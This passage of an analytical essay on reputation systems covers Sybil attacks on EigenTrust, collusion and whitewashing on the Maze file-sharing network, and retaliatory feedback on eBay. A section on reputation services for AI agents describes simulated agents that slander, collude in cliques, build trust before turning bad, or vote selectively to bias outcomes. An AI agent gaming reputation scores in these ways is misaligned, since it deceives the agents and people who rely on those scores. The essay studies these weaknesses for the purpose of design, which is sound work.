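The proof uses a single attack. Since the function is not trivial, there is some network in which Ann outranks Bob. Bob creates a copy of every user, including Ann and himself, and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The system now contains two identical networks with no ratings between them. Swapping each user with their copy leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Ann and her copy the same score. Bob controls Ann's copy, so he now has an identity that scores as high as Ann, who used to outrank him.

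Bob needed no help and did not have to alter any genuine ratings. Copying a network of 100,000 people would take 100,000 accounts, but Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if an attacker can add only one identity.

Pre-trusted peers break the symmetry between the original users and their copies. P is on the designers' list and its copy is not, so swapping them changes the scores. Trust enters the network only at P, and no original user rates a copy, so the copies all get zero. Bob could rate them, but he would only be passing on trust he has already received.

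This defeats the attack in the proof, but not every Sybil attack. In the four-peer example, suppose that M2 does not exist and M1 rates nobody. M1's unit of trust then goes to P, and the scores at *a* = 0.2 are 0.47 for P, 0.38 for G and 0.15 for M1. If M1 now invents a single false identity, M2, and the two rate each other, M1 rises to 0.26 and overtakes G, who falls to 0.24. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof, but EigenTrust is not one of them (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*).

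Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, reached the same conclusion through simulation. He classifies EigenTrust as symmetric because its pre-trusted peers are the same for every reader. By the definition above it is not symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In his simulated market, attackers exchanged ratings with their own false identities. One false identity raised an attacker's score measurably, and with 50, the score more than doubled.

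### The price of pre-trusted peers

Kamvar and colleagues wanted a network whose users set and enforce their own standards without a central authority. But the list of pre-trusted peers, which they call essential to their method, is a small central authority. They warn that none of these peers may belong to a malicious collective and recommend choosing very few. They leave open how to choose the peers, and none of the six attacks they test includes a pre-trusted peer that turns malicious.

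In the four-peer example, if somebody bribes P to trust M1 instead of G, G's score falls to zero because nobody else rates it. P keeps 0.20, and the colluders share the remaining 0.80. With only a few pre-trusted peers, fewer can go wrong, but each one is more valuable to an attacker.

Traupman calls the power of pre-trusted peers "an invitation for corruption", and found that they can misuse it with little damage to their own standing. In his simulations, false identities created by a pre-trusted peer had scores about nine times as high as those created by anyone else, while the peer's own score fell by roughly 5%. The peer could cheat others through these identities, then discard the identities when complaints arrived.

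EigenTrust therefore only has to assume good behavior from a small group, the pre-trusted peers. Most peers may be malicious, but the designers have to know a few who are not and never will be. This requirement is reasonable when a network is small and its founders still take part. It becomes harder to meet when pre-trusted status is worth money, because a pre-trusted peer can be a rational user too.

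### The same assumptions in scores for AI agents

Designers have recently proposed reputation systems for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that publishes scores for data sources, software tools and other agents. An agent checks the score before using one of these and submits a rating afterwards.

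Cairn's scores run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. They move away from 0.5 as evidence accumulates and drift back as it ages, with each rating losing half its weight every three days. A single rating of 0 lowers a new tool's score only to 0.458, but ten in quick succession lower it to 0.18, whether they come from ten dissatisfied agents or from one party with ten accounts. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

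They tested the formula on simulated agents with six scripted behaviours. Honest agents answered correctly and rated truthfully. Faulty agents sometimes answered wrongly, and a third type always did, but both rated truthfully. The other three types slandered everyone, praised only their own clique, or worked well for a while and then turned bad. The EigenTrust simulations had no counterpart to the third type, because every peer that uploaded bogus files on purpose also rated dishonestly.

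The results depended on an honest majority. The system almost never flagged an honest agent as bad while slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the number of slanderers approached the number of honest raters. Colluding cliques also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Cairn has no pre-trusted peers, so nothing offsets a majority of false ratings. Here Cairn fits the description by Kash and colleagues better than EigenTrust does.

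Chard and colleagues also found that a score can become less accurate when users rely on it too strictly. When agents chose partners at random, or in proportion to their scores, the system identified liars with an F1 of 1.00 and 0.94 respectively (F1 measures detection accuracy and has a maximum of 1). When agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody dealt with low-scoring agents any more and no new ratings arrived to expose the liars. EigenTrust gives a tenth of downloads to peers with a score of zero, which keeps some evidence coming in but also lets some bogus files through.

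A rational agent can also exploit the ageing of ratings. In 95% of cases the system caught agents that worked well and then turned bad, and other agents mostly stopped using them. But as the evidence faded, those agents came back into use and the system had to catch them again. Suppose a tool's record amounts to 20 recent ratings of 0. Cairn's published formula gives it a score of about 0.10, which recovers to 0.44 after twelve idle days. The tool's operator gets much of the benefit of whitewashing without changing the tool's name. Fading is still useful because services are repaired and old complaints become misleading.

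Chard and colleagues then rated real agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model judged three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. Its average rating of an agent had almost no correlation (0.02) with the agent's karma, the platform's points total. This is evidence against using popularity to measure quality, at least as the model judged it. It provides little evidence about gaming, because the agents wrote their comments before they had a Cairn score to gain or lose.

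*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. An agent's voting weight combines its own record with its EigenTrust score. The record improves when the community accepts the agent's contributions or when its vote agrees with the final decision, and worsens in the opposite cases.

Johnson assumes that honest agents hold most of the voting weight and argues that the system will then increase their weight. He concedes that this argument is circular. It shows that an honest majority can sustain itself, but not that the system can produce one. If dishonest agents held most of the weight, the same rules would penalise honest voters for disagreeing.

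Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven scripted types, in two mixtures, and measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were good. With 40% honest agents, precision was 0.826 using reputation and 0.791 using a simple majority vote. With 25% honest agents, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. Reputation helped more when fewer agents were honest. Honest agents did not need to be a majority for it to help, probably because the others did not vote as a block. Some approved everything, some copied the most reputable voter, and some malfunctioned.

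Hiding votes until voting closed helped more than weighting them by reputation. Precision fell by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points without hidden votes, and by 3.2 to 6.9 points without reputation weights. Johnson also applied the system to 202,315 ratings from Community Notes, in which users of the social network X judge notes that add context to posts. On notes with at most 15 ratings, the system agreed with the programme's own decisions 99.5% of the time, against 98.0% for a majority vote. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it agreed 95.0% of the time, against 98.2% for a majority vote. Scoring raters seems most useful when there are few of them, which is also when a few false identities could do the most harm.

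Johnson is too optimistic about that danger. Citing Cheng and Friedman, he states that EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents is Sybil-proof because a group of false identities cannot have more trust than enters from outside. Traupman's simulations contradict this, and so does the four-peer example, where the colluders receive 0.094 from outside in each round and end up with 0.47. Johnson does point out that his limit on each identity's influence offers little protection when someone can create thousands of agents at almost no cost.

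Johnson also describes a limit that no rule about conduct can remove. An agent can bias the results without breaking any rule by contributing only when the outcome is likely to favour it. A network of such agents can bias the results more, while each agent's record still looks correct. Johnson's simulation includes agents that exploit the rules selectively and others that build up trust before abusing it. But he fixed the number of each at the start, so honest agents never adopt these strategies after seeing others benefit from them.

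## Maze: what users did with a points score

Maze's users were real people who could change their behaviour, unlike the peers in the EigenTrust simulations, which followed fixed rules regardless of what they might have gained by breaking them. Researchers at Peking University wrote and ran Maze, a file-sharing program released in September 2003. Its central servers handled searches and received a report of every transfer, so the researchers could see the whole network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *Deployment of a Large-scale Peer-to-Peer Social Network*, counted over 210,000 registered users by July 2004. They estimated that about three quarters were on CERNET, the fast network that serves Chinese universities.

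### How users earned and spent points

Each new user started with 4,096 points. Uploading a megabyte earned 1.5 points. Downloading used 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 MB of a file, 0.7 for the next 300 MB, 0.4 for the next 400 MB and 0.1 after that. When a user downloaded a 1,000 MB film, the downloader therefore lost 100 + 210 + 160 + 20 = 490 points and the uploader earned 1,500.

Users with more points got a better place in the queue. Maze ordered requests by arrival time minus 3 log₁₀ *P*, where *P* is the user's points total, so multiplying a total by ten always gave the same head start. Users with fewer than 512 points could download only at a reduced speed. Maze also published an "altruistic list" of the highest scorers, whose files anyone could browse, and users on the Maze forum treated them as celebrities.

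Users set the point values themselves in long discussions on the forum. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) describes a vote to award more points for uploads than were deducted for downloads. An earlier version of the paper explains that if uploaders had earned only what downloaders lost, people with slow connections or unpopular files would have struggled to earn enough points.

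Unlike Kazaa users, Maze users could not announce a false level, because a central server kept the totals. But the server counted megabytes and could not detect whether anyone wanted them.

### Points from nothing

If two users send each other 10 GB, each earns 15,000 points for uploading and loses at most 10,000 for downloading. Both gain at least 5,000 points, more than the starting balance. The discount on large files raises the gain further.

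| Size of the files exchanged | Earned by uploading 10 GB | Paid for downloading 10 GB | Gain for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB or less | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 GB | 15,000 | 4,900 | 10,100 |
| One file of 10 GB | 15,000 | 1,390 | 13,610 |

A user with two computers did not need a partner. He could register a new account on the second computer and use it to download from his main account. When the new account downloads a 3 GB disc image, it loses 690 points and the main account gains 4,500. After five downloads, the main account has gained 22,500 points and the new account has 646 left. The user can then abandon the new account and register another. Lian and colleagues call these "spam accounts". This method earns more points per gigabyte transferred than working as a pair, because the main account doesn't have to download anything in return.

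Maze could have stopped the pairs by letting uploaders gain no more points than downloaders lost. That would only have slowed the spam accounts, because their owners could still have collected up to 4,096 points from each new account's allowance, which was there to let newcomers in.

### Did the points make people share?

Yang, Chen and colleagues thought Maze's points had encouraged sharing. The average user offered over 5 GB of files, and when someone asked for a file on the forum, other users often flooded that person with offers because they wanted the points. Lian and colleagues also thought the points had encouraged sharing. They mention some users who uploaded huge amounts, seldom downloaded anything, and said on the forum that they wanted to become celebrities.

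However, nobody ran Maze without points for comparison, and most users had fast university connections on which uploading was little burden.

Inflation made point totals a poor guide to how much users shared. Every megabyte transferred added at least half a point to the system. In the month that Lian and colleagues studied, from 19 February to 24 March 2005, users moved more than 437 TB. This created at least 218 million points, or about 1,350 for each active user, not counting the allowances for newcomers. Someone who downloaded only 1 GB files could keep a level balance by uploading a third as much, so a user's total could rise even if he took more than he gave. Inflation also made it easier to stay above the fixed threshold of 512 points. Lian and colleagues noted the inflation but had seen no harm from it.

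### Users who started again

By 2004, users had found several ways to raise their points. Some ran several copies of Maze on one computer and transferred files between them. Others disguised their files as new and popular ones to attract downloads, or filled the descriptions with common search terms. The most common trick was whitewashing, which meant switching to a new identity when downloading had cut a user's points significantly. Yang, Chen and colleagues report that 20% of all users did this.

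About 74% of accounts were the only one on their machine. The other machines hosted only a few accounts each, enough to raise somebody's points but not to disrupt the network. People who contribute little run out of points soonest, so free riders were probably more common among people with several accounts. But a spam account downloads without uploading, so it looks just like a free rider's account even when its owner is trying to raise a main account's points.

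The 20% figure is the kind of count that was missing for Kazaa. Kash and colleagues warned that designers cannot rely on only a few users departing from the protocol, and one in five is more than a few. Still, four in five users did not register again, although doing so was free and a new account was clearly better than an old one with 400 points. Users' friends and standing were tied to their names, and some people did not need the points.

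### Four ways of looking for collusion

Lian and colleagues then searched for collusion in the log from early 2005, which covered more than 161,000 users and 32 million transfers. Because they could not know what users intended, they built four detectors for traffic patterns that would have the same effect on points as deliberate collusion.

| Detector | Warning sign | What it turned up | What escaped it |
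|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One user sends another the same files again and again | 148 links that had carried their data more than ten times over | Users who spread the repeats over several accounts |
| Pairs | Two users send each other more than they send everyone else | 73 of the 28,000 pairs that had exchanged files | Spam accounts and larger groups |
| Spam accounts | Uploads go to many accounts on few machines | Heavy uploaders with up to seven accounts per machine | Pairs, and users with one steady partner |
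| Traffic concentration | Most uploads go to a single machine | Seven users who had each sent over 60% of at least 50 GB to one machine | Users with smaller totals, and one whose share was 39% |

The repetition detector assumed that colluders have no reason to look for new files to share. One user, called Alice in the study, sent a partner 126 GB, of which only 7.5 GB was distinct. She sent one 3 GB disc image 29 times. The repeats came close together, which made innocent explanations, such as replacing a lost file, less likely.

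When Lian and colleagues drew the 100 links with the most repetition, they saw several pairs, one group of three and four stars. In a star, one user uploads to several others and takes nothing back. They concluded that the receiving accounts were probably spam accounts. But the user at the centre of one star, Ted, was the largest uploader on Maze, with 3.8 TB in the month, and the eight users to whom he had sent repeated files had unrelated internet addresses. Lian and colleagues concluded that he was probably honest, although a detector that looked only at repetition would have flagged him.

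Pairs were the simplest pattern. Fred and Gary sent each other 24 GB and 23 GB, and together sent less than 7 GB to everyone else. In a more lopsided pair, Cindy sent Harry 81 GB and received 27 GB. Harry earned 40,500 points for his uploads. He would have lost 81,000 points for his downloads if the files had been small, but only 39,690 if they had been 1 GB each. Lian and colleagues say that he came out ahead, which is possible only because of the discount on large files.

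A larger group can evade the pair detector by spreading its traffic evenly among its members. In a group of four, each pair then accounts for only a third of what its two members upload, below the threshold of one half. Lian and colleagues found few groups of three or more, but their tools were better at finding pairs.

To find stars, Lian and colleagues divided the number of accounts that had downloaded from a user by the number of machines behind those accounts. For most users the ratio was between one and two, because whitewashing was common. Jane's ratio was seven. Seven accounts on one machine had downloaded about 16.5 GB of the 19 GB she uploaded, at closely matching times. Typical spam accounts lasted a day or two and downloaded only from their owner. Mary's five accounts did not quite fit this pattern, because they had also downloaded related episodes of a Korean television programme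 from another user, but Lian and colleagues still counted her as a colluder.

The traffic concentration detector covers both pairs and stars, because colluders have many accounts but few computers. Ordinary users who had uploaded 10 GB had usually sent about 10% of it to the machine that received the most, and those who had uploaded 1 TB had usually sent about 1%. Nancy had sent 95% of her 50 GB to one machine. The pair detector had missed her because she received nothing in return, and the spam-account detector had missed her because the machine held only about one account. Lian and colleagues believed that a lower volume threshold would have caught every colluder they knew of. It would have caught five of the six that the detector missed, but not Bob, who sent 39% of his 251 GB to one machine. To catch him, they would also have had to lower the 60% concentration threshold.

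### Who colluded, and how surely

The 73 pairs contained at most 146 people, less than 0.1% of those active that month. Whitewashing was about two hundred times as common in the 2004 figures. The difference in effort probably explains much of this. A pair had to send gigabytes back and forth over a good connection, and most colluding pairs had similar addresses, which suggests that they were near each other. Registering again took far less work. Kash and colleagues' prediction is about easy tricks, and the trick that spread on Maze was an easy one. The comparison is rough because the thresholds picked out only the most blatant pairs.

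It is less clear why anyone took the harder route of colluding. A user who only wanted files could whitewash, as Lian and colleagues point out, so those who colluded probably cared about keeping one account with its high total and list of friends. The queue formula supports this. Going from 4,096 points to 40,960 brought a head start of 3 units, and the next 3 units required another 368,640 points. Someone who kept uploading the same disc image long after that was more likely seeking a place on the altruistic list than a faster download.

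The colluders were not simply bad users either. Cindy sent 23 GB to people other than Harry, and the average user was responsible for about 2.7 GB of traffic in the month. She was uploading generously while she was cheating. Her points total, which included the 81 GB she sent to Harry, greatly overstated what she did for others, but a system that expelled her would have lost a good source of files.

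All of these accusations rest on inference. Two friends may like the same films, and some "pairs" may be one person moving files between a desktop and a laptop, which would inflate the points without any intent to cheat. The researchers also had trouble identifying individual machines. Hard drive serial numbers were not always unique, so they combined them with internet addresses. But many addresses change from day to day, so one computer can look like several, which makes a colluder's traffic look more widely spread than it is. For that reason, Lian and colleagues did not think the concentration detector was ready for the live network.

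Colluders in Maze were not hiding, because the system had no defence against collusion. That made them easier for the researchers to detect, an advantage no operator would keep for long. A colluder could defeat the repetition detector by changing a single bit in the file before each transfer. The researchers wrote that whether users would change their behaviour once they knew about the detectors "remains to be seen". Two decades later, the survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes collusion as particularly challenging to detect because the participants coordinate.

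### EigenTrust on real transfers

Lian and colleagues also used the log to test EigenTrust, which scores each peer by the trust it receives from other peers, weighted by those peers' own scores. They set each user's trust in another in proportion to how much the user had downloaded from that person. In the original design users rate each download, but in this version a bogus film counted as much as a good one. They chose ten well-known users they had dealt with on the forum as the pre-trusted peers, and set the constant *a* to 0.1, so that a tenth of all trust returned to these ten in each round.

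Lian and colleagues looked at the EigenTrust scores of the 9,568 users who had uploaded more than 10 GB. Scores generally rose with uploads, but the users fell into two bands. For the same amount of uploading, the 551 users in the lower band had scores about a thousand times lower than those in the upper band. Some of the 14 colluders the researchers had identified were in the lower band, but many were in the upper one, so EigenTrust had not separated the colluders from everyone else. Mary, with a score of zero, did not appear on the chart.

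EigenTrust gives Mary a zero, as Kamvar and colleagues intended. Nobody downloads from spam accounts, so they have no trust to pass on, and sending 31 GB to one adds nothing to the sender's score. The method does misjudge honest users whose customers have little trust and colluders who have one good customer.

### Wayne, whose customers were all neighbours

Wayne uploaded 290 GB and downloaded 3.9 GB. His files went to 722 accounts on 614 machines, and the timing of the transfers showed no sign of coordination. His score was in the lower band, even though he was as close to a model user as anyone in the log.

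Most of Wayne's customers attended the same university. *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat* (Lian, Peng and colleagues, 2006) reports 4,224 users there and 156,272 elsewhere. The university's users downloaded 15 TB from one another and 5.6 TB from outsiders. Trust passes from downloader to uploader, so about 27% of the trust they gave went to outsiders. Outsiders downloaded 416 TB from one another and only 172 GB from the university, so about 0.04% of their trust went to the university. If the university and the rest of Maze are treated as two blocks and trust follows traffic, the university ends up with about 0.1% of all trust, although it had 2.6% of the users. Even if Wayne supplied the whole campus, he would get only a share of that 0.1%.

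EigenTrust cannot distinguish a campus like this from a ring of colluders, because in both groups members mostly endorse one another and outsiders show little interest in them. It can resist rings only by giving all such groups little trust. The lower band seems to consist largely of these local suppliers. Its members had served users at about 98 addresses on average, in two large blocks of neighbouring addresses, while those in the upper band had served about 300 addresses in 59 blocks. Lian, Peng and colleagues estimate that roughly 5% of Maze users belonged to such clusters. They found two local suppliers with more than 300 GB of uploads who ranked level with an outsider who had uploaded less than 10 GB.

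Wayne's score was more appropriate for some users than for others. People elsewhere had received almost nothing from his university, and Lian and colleagues concede that it may be fair for them to treat him like a colluder. His fellow students had every reason to put him first. A global score is the same for both groups, so if Maze had used it, students would have had reason to favour distant strangers over Wayne, despite the slower connections. The team's remedy, multi-level tit-for-tat, ranks users partly by each downloader's own experience. Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues later confirmed in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack* (2012) that community structure is a general weakness of EigenTrust.

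### Larry, who had one good customer

Larry uploaded 29.7 GB, of which 29 GB went to four spam accounts on a single machine. He still ranked 334th, above most users who had uploaded more than 30 GB to real people, although by the logic that applied to Mary he should have scored almost nothing.

Larry got his rank because Ted, the largest uploader and one of the ten pre-trusted peers, downloaded from him. Ted downloaded only 124 MB in the whole month, and 734 KB of that, or 0.59%, came from Larry. Without this one transfer, Larry would have ranked 1,905th.

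A small share of Ted's downloads raised Larry's score so much mainly because Ted is pre-trusted. The ten pre-trusted peers share a tenth of all trust in each round, so Ted always has at least 1% of the total, or 10,000 millionths. He passes on nine tenths of his trust in proportion to his downloads, and Larry's 0.59% share of that is 53 millionths. Larry's score actually rose by 58 millionths, from 8.2 to 66, so Ted's pre-trusted status explains nearly all of the gain. An average user on a network of 161,000 has about 6 millionths.

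Each user has one unit of trust to divide among the people he downloads from, however little he downloads. If Ted had downloaded 124 GB in total, the 734 KB he took from Larry would have given Larry a thousandth as much trust. Endorsements count most when they come from users who upload a lot. On Maze, some of these users downloaded almost nothing, so any stranger they happened to take a file from received a large share of their trust.

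Ted only partly explains Larry's score. Larry had also sent 200 MB to other reputable users, and without those uploads his score would have been 0.074 millionths, in the lower band. So less than 1% of his uploads multiplied his score by about 900.

Lian and colleagues found that lowering *a*, which reduces reliance on the pre-trusted peers, also reduced Larry's score. But halving *a* would double the score of a closed ring of colluders that received the same trust from outside, so the designer has to choose between helping people like Larry and helping rings.

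Buying an endorsement from a famous website is expensive, but Lian and colleagues point out that people on a file-sharing network download from whoever has the file. Ted, for example, had no reason to check Larry's record before downloading 734 KB from him, and nothing happened to Ted afterwards. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) likewise criticizes scoring methods of this kind because peers who give misleading endorsements may face no significant consequences.

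Larry may have been lucky, as Lian and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody on Maze was trying to raise an EigenTrust score, because the researchers calculated it afterwards and it had no effect on downloads. That made this an easier test for EigenTrust than a live trial would be. If the score had set the order of the download queue, a user in Larry's position would only have needed to find out what Ted was looking for and offer it to him, which is much less work than sending 29 GB to himself.

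Traffic concentration did better on the same log, with high values for all 14 colluders and low ones for Wayne and the other local supplier. It measures how many machines a user has served and ignores how well connected their owners are, so a campus of 614 machines counts in Wayne's favour. The comparison favours traffic concentration, because Lian and colleagues had used it, among other measures, to identify the colluders, and because users had no reason yet to spread their false traffic over borrowed machines.

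## eBay: sellers who vary their effort and ratings given in revenge

A good score on eBay brought its owner a reward, unlike an EigenTrust score on Maze. Studies of eBay generally find that better-rated sellers sell more often and at higher prices (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*). The site's users traded goods worth $60 billion in 2007 (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012, *Engineering Trust*). Bad ratings were the main deterrent to cheating, but some sellers had much more to fear from them than others.

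### How a long record weakens the incentive

From 2003, eBay published the percentage of each user's ratings that were positive. One negative rating lowers the score of a seller with 50 positive ratings from 100% to 98.0%, and that of a seller with 5,000 from 100% to 99.98%. If each saves $20 by passing off a scratched camera as perfect and gets one negative rating for it, the small seller's score falls nearly a hundred times as far as the large seller's.

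A buyer who reasons carefully will react in much the same way. If careful sellers satisfy 95% of their customers and careless ones 70%, a buyer who thinks a seller equally likely to be either should lower the probability that the seller is careful from 50% to 14% after seeing one complaint. A buyer who was already 99.9% sure that the seller was careful should lower it only to 99.4%.

A seller who notices this can make less effort. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when others see only imperfect evidence of a player's conduct, the player cannot forever maintain a reputation for behaviour that would not otherwise be in the player's interest. Applied to eBay, their model has one long-lived seller who faces an endless series of buyers, each of whom buys once. The seller may be *committed*, making the same effort every time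 whether or not it pays, or *ordinary*, doing whatever is most profitable over her whole career. Buyers see a public record of results, which, as in Dellarocas's model, does not fully reveal the seller's effort.

Read as a sale, one of their examples has the following payoffs, with the seller's first.

| | Buyer trusts the seller | Buyer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes an effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
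| Seller makes no effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, the seller does better by making no effort, whatever the buyer does. The buyer expects this and is cautious, so each gets a payoff of 1. If the seller had made an effort and the buyer had trusted her, the seller would have got 2 and the buyer 3. A reputation is supposed to make this better outcome possible, because buyers who think the seller may be committed to making an effort will trust her.

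Suppose buyers were sure that even an ordinary seller was making an effort at some point in her career. Both types would then produce good and bad results equally often, so buyers would learn nothing about her type from a bad result and would treat her the same after a complaint as after praise. But if complaints do her no harm, an ordinary seller gains by making no effort, so the buyers would be wrong. An ordinary seller must therefore make less effort some of the time at every stage. Her results will be slightly worse than a committed seller's, and given enough sales buyers will work out that she is ordinary. This argument assumes that buyers and seller respond only to her current reputation, but Cripps and colleagues prove the result for every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, and however patient the seller is.

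Buyers can take a long time to learn that a seller is not committed. If an ordinary seller takes care over nine sales in ten, then at the satisfaction rates above, 7.5% of her customers are unhappy, against 5% of a committed seller's. A buyer who knows these rates, sees every result and starts out 99% sure that she is committed will need about 1,600 sales, on average, to become 99% sure that she is not. The typical eBay seller never made that many sales. In the sample that Klein and colleagues drew in May 2007, which over-represented large sellers, the median user had a feedback score of 88. An earlier theorem by Fudenberg and Levine, which Cripps and colleagues discuss, shows that a sufficiently patient seller earns nearly as much on average as if buyers knew she was committed. This is compatible with buyers eventually learning that she is not, because the theorem counts profits from the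 start of her career, when buyers are still unsure.

The proof depends on several conditions. Any result must be possible after any level of effort. If buyers could observe effort, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep her honest indefinitely. Buyers must also be able to infer the level of effort from how often good results occur, and they must have one clearly best response to a committed seller. Finally, the seller's type must stay the same. If accounts sometimes passed to new owners, buyers could never be certain whom they were dealing with, and a reputation could keep its value. Cripps and colleagues think a model of lasting reputations needs something like this to renew buyers' doubt.

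An ordinary seller can still have an incentive to make an effort after she loses her reputation. If results reveal effort clearly enough and she is patient, there are equilibria in which everyone knows she is ordinary and she makes an effort half the time. In these equilibria, each buyer looks only at her latest result and trusts her more readily if it was good. This resembles Dellarocas's finding that publishing only the most recent rating can be enough. However, she loses the extra trust she had while buyers thought she might be committed.

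A global reputation score can therefore become worse at motivating sellers as it gets better at sorting them. A longer record better separates committed sellers, the "good users" that designers have in mind, from ordinary ones, but it also makes each rating matter less to an ordinary seller deciding how carefully to pack a parcel.

### After the first complaint

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used the histories of a panel of eBay sellers to study what happened after each received a first negative rating. A seller's sales were growing by 5% a week before the rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If both rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would have reached about 163 without the negative rating and fallen to about 43 with it.

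Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. An earlier version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* has a model that accounts for this. In the model, a clean record is valuable, so the seller works to protect it. The first negative rating reduces that value, so the seller tries less hard and gets more negative ratings.

The model predicts that sellers with damaged records will slacken, the opposite of what the percentages above might suggest. Both the prediction and the percentages can be right, because a seller's effort depends on how much the next rating can still change their reputation. That effect is greatest for a seller with a short, spotless record, and it shrinks as the record grows longer or picks up complaints.

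The faster arrival of later complaints could have other causes. Buyers may be more willing to complain once they see that someone else has. A seller who falls ill, or takes on more orders than he can handle, will get several complaints in a row without making any decision about his reputation. The fall in sales is easier to interpret, although part of it might come from sellers who were already losing interest in the business.

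Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. One would expect this of sellers who know they have few sales left and take advantage of their good reputation, as in Ahmed and Hailes's model. But some may have left because of the negative ratings.

A seller could also get a good record without selling anything. The model in the earlier version implies that better sellers have more to gain from "buying a reputation", which means collecting praise as a buyer. This was possible on eBay because the feedback score counted praise for paying promptly the same as praise for delivering as promised. Someone planning to sell laptops could order a postcard from each of 100 dealers, pay at once, and perhaps open for business with a score near 100. All 100 dealers would be telling the truth,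 but only about how the person behaved as a buyer. Bolton and colleagues found that about 65% of traders in one of their datasets had both bought and sold, so many scores mixed the two kinds of feedback.

### Ratings given in revenge

eBay published each rating as soon as a user submitted it, so whichever side of a sale rated second could respond to the other's rating. Bolton and colleagues analysed 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007, in seven countries and six categories of goods. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both did so in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of the time when the buyer had already done so and 51% of the time when the buyer had not.

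The order in which the buyer and seller rated each other is more revealing. The table covers sales in which both left a rating. "Problematic" ratings include negative ratings, neutral ratings and ratings that the two parties later withdrew.

| Ratings | Sales | Who usually rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 451,227 | The seller, in over 70% of cases |
| Both problematic | 4,924 | The seller, in over 85% of cases |
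| Only the buyer's problematic | 3,239 | The buyer, in over 70% of cases |
| Only the seller's problematic | 357 | The seller, in most cases |

When the buyer complained first and both sides left ratings, the seller gave the buyer a problematic rating more than four times out of five. Of the 4,924 sales with two problematic ratings, the buyer complained first in at least 85%, or about 4,190. In fewer than 30% of the 3,239 others, or about 970, the buyer complained first and still got a positive rating. When buyers were content, sellers gave them a problematic rating in less than one sale in a thousand.

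Bolton and colleagues found that buyers' and sellers' ratings agreed more closely when the seller rated second. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the figure was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. The order shouldn't matter if matching complaints arose only because a bad sale annoyed both parties. Sellers who gave a negative rating also did so faster after receiving one, with a median delay of 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days after a positive rating from the buyer.

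Bolton and colleagues suggest several motives for retaliation. Some sellers were probably just angry. Others may have wanted a reputation for retaliating, since future buyers could read the exchange in the seller's history. Retaliation also gave the seller something to bargain with. From 2004, eBay removed ratings if both parties agreed to withdraw them, so a buyer who had received an unfair rating had a reason to withdraw her fair rating of the seller.

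Buyers learned to protect themselves from retaliation. Klein and colleagues found that, under the old rules, buyers became substantially more likely to leave a negative rating towards the end of the rating period, when the seller was less likely to respond. Other buyers stayed silent or gave praise they did not mean. In January 2008 eBay announced that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback" and that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did.

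Buyers need many more results to judge a seller when unhappy customers hide their complaints. In the example above, a buyer needed about 1,600 results to identify a seller who took care over nine sales in ten. If three out of four unhappy customers leave praise to avoid a revenge rating, the number rises to about 6,700.

Many of the people giving that false praise were honest traders who needed a clean score for their own sales and found that an accurate rating could lower it if the other trader retaliated. The system's own rules gave good users a reason to rate dishonestly, even without collusion.

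### eBay changes the rules

Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, saw a risk in the obvious fix of stopping sellers from reacting to buyers' ratings, because reciprocity also did some good. Buyers and sellers were more likely to give a rating after receiving one, so many satisfied customers probably rated because the other side did. If they stopped while angry customers kept complaining, the record would go from showing too few bad sales to showing too many.

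They compared two proposals that kept most of the existing system. Under "blind" feedback, neither side could see the other's rating before giving its own. The other proposal kept the two-way ratings unchanged and added a separate rating that only buyers could give.

Other websites had tried similar rules, but they differed from eBay in too many ways for a clean comparison, and one of the proposals had major features that no existing market shared. Records of real sales also omit what it costs a seller to take care and how much a buyer values an item, so they can't show whether trade has become more efficient. Bolton and colleagues therefore ran laboratory experiments, where researchers can set both the seller's costs and the buyer's valuation. They concluded that changing how feedback information flows through the system can make reputations more accurate and lead to more trust and more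 efficient trade. Testing a rule in a laboratory is safer than testing it in a live market, where it could backfire, but participants have much less at stake than people who sell for a living.

eBay chose the separate rating. From May 2007, buyers could award one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only the averages for the past twelve months, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell who had given what. A buyer could leave a public compliment and two anonymous stars for the same sale. But the stars came only as an addition to an ordinary rating, so a buyer who was afraid to leave any public rating could not award stars either.

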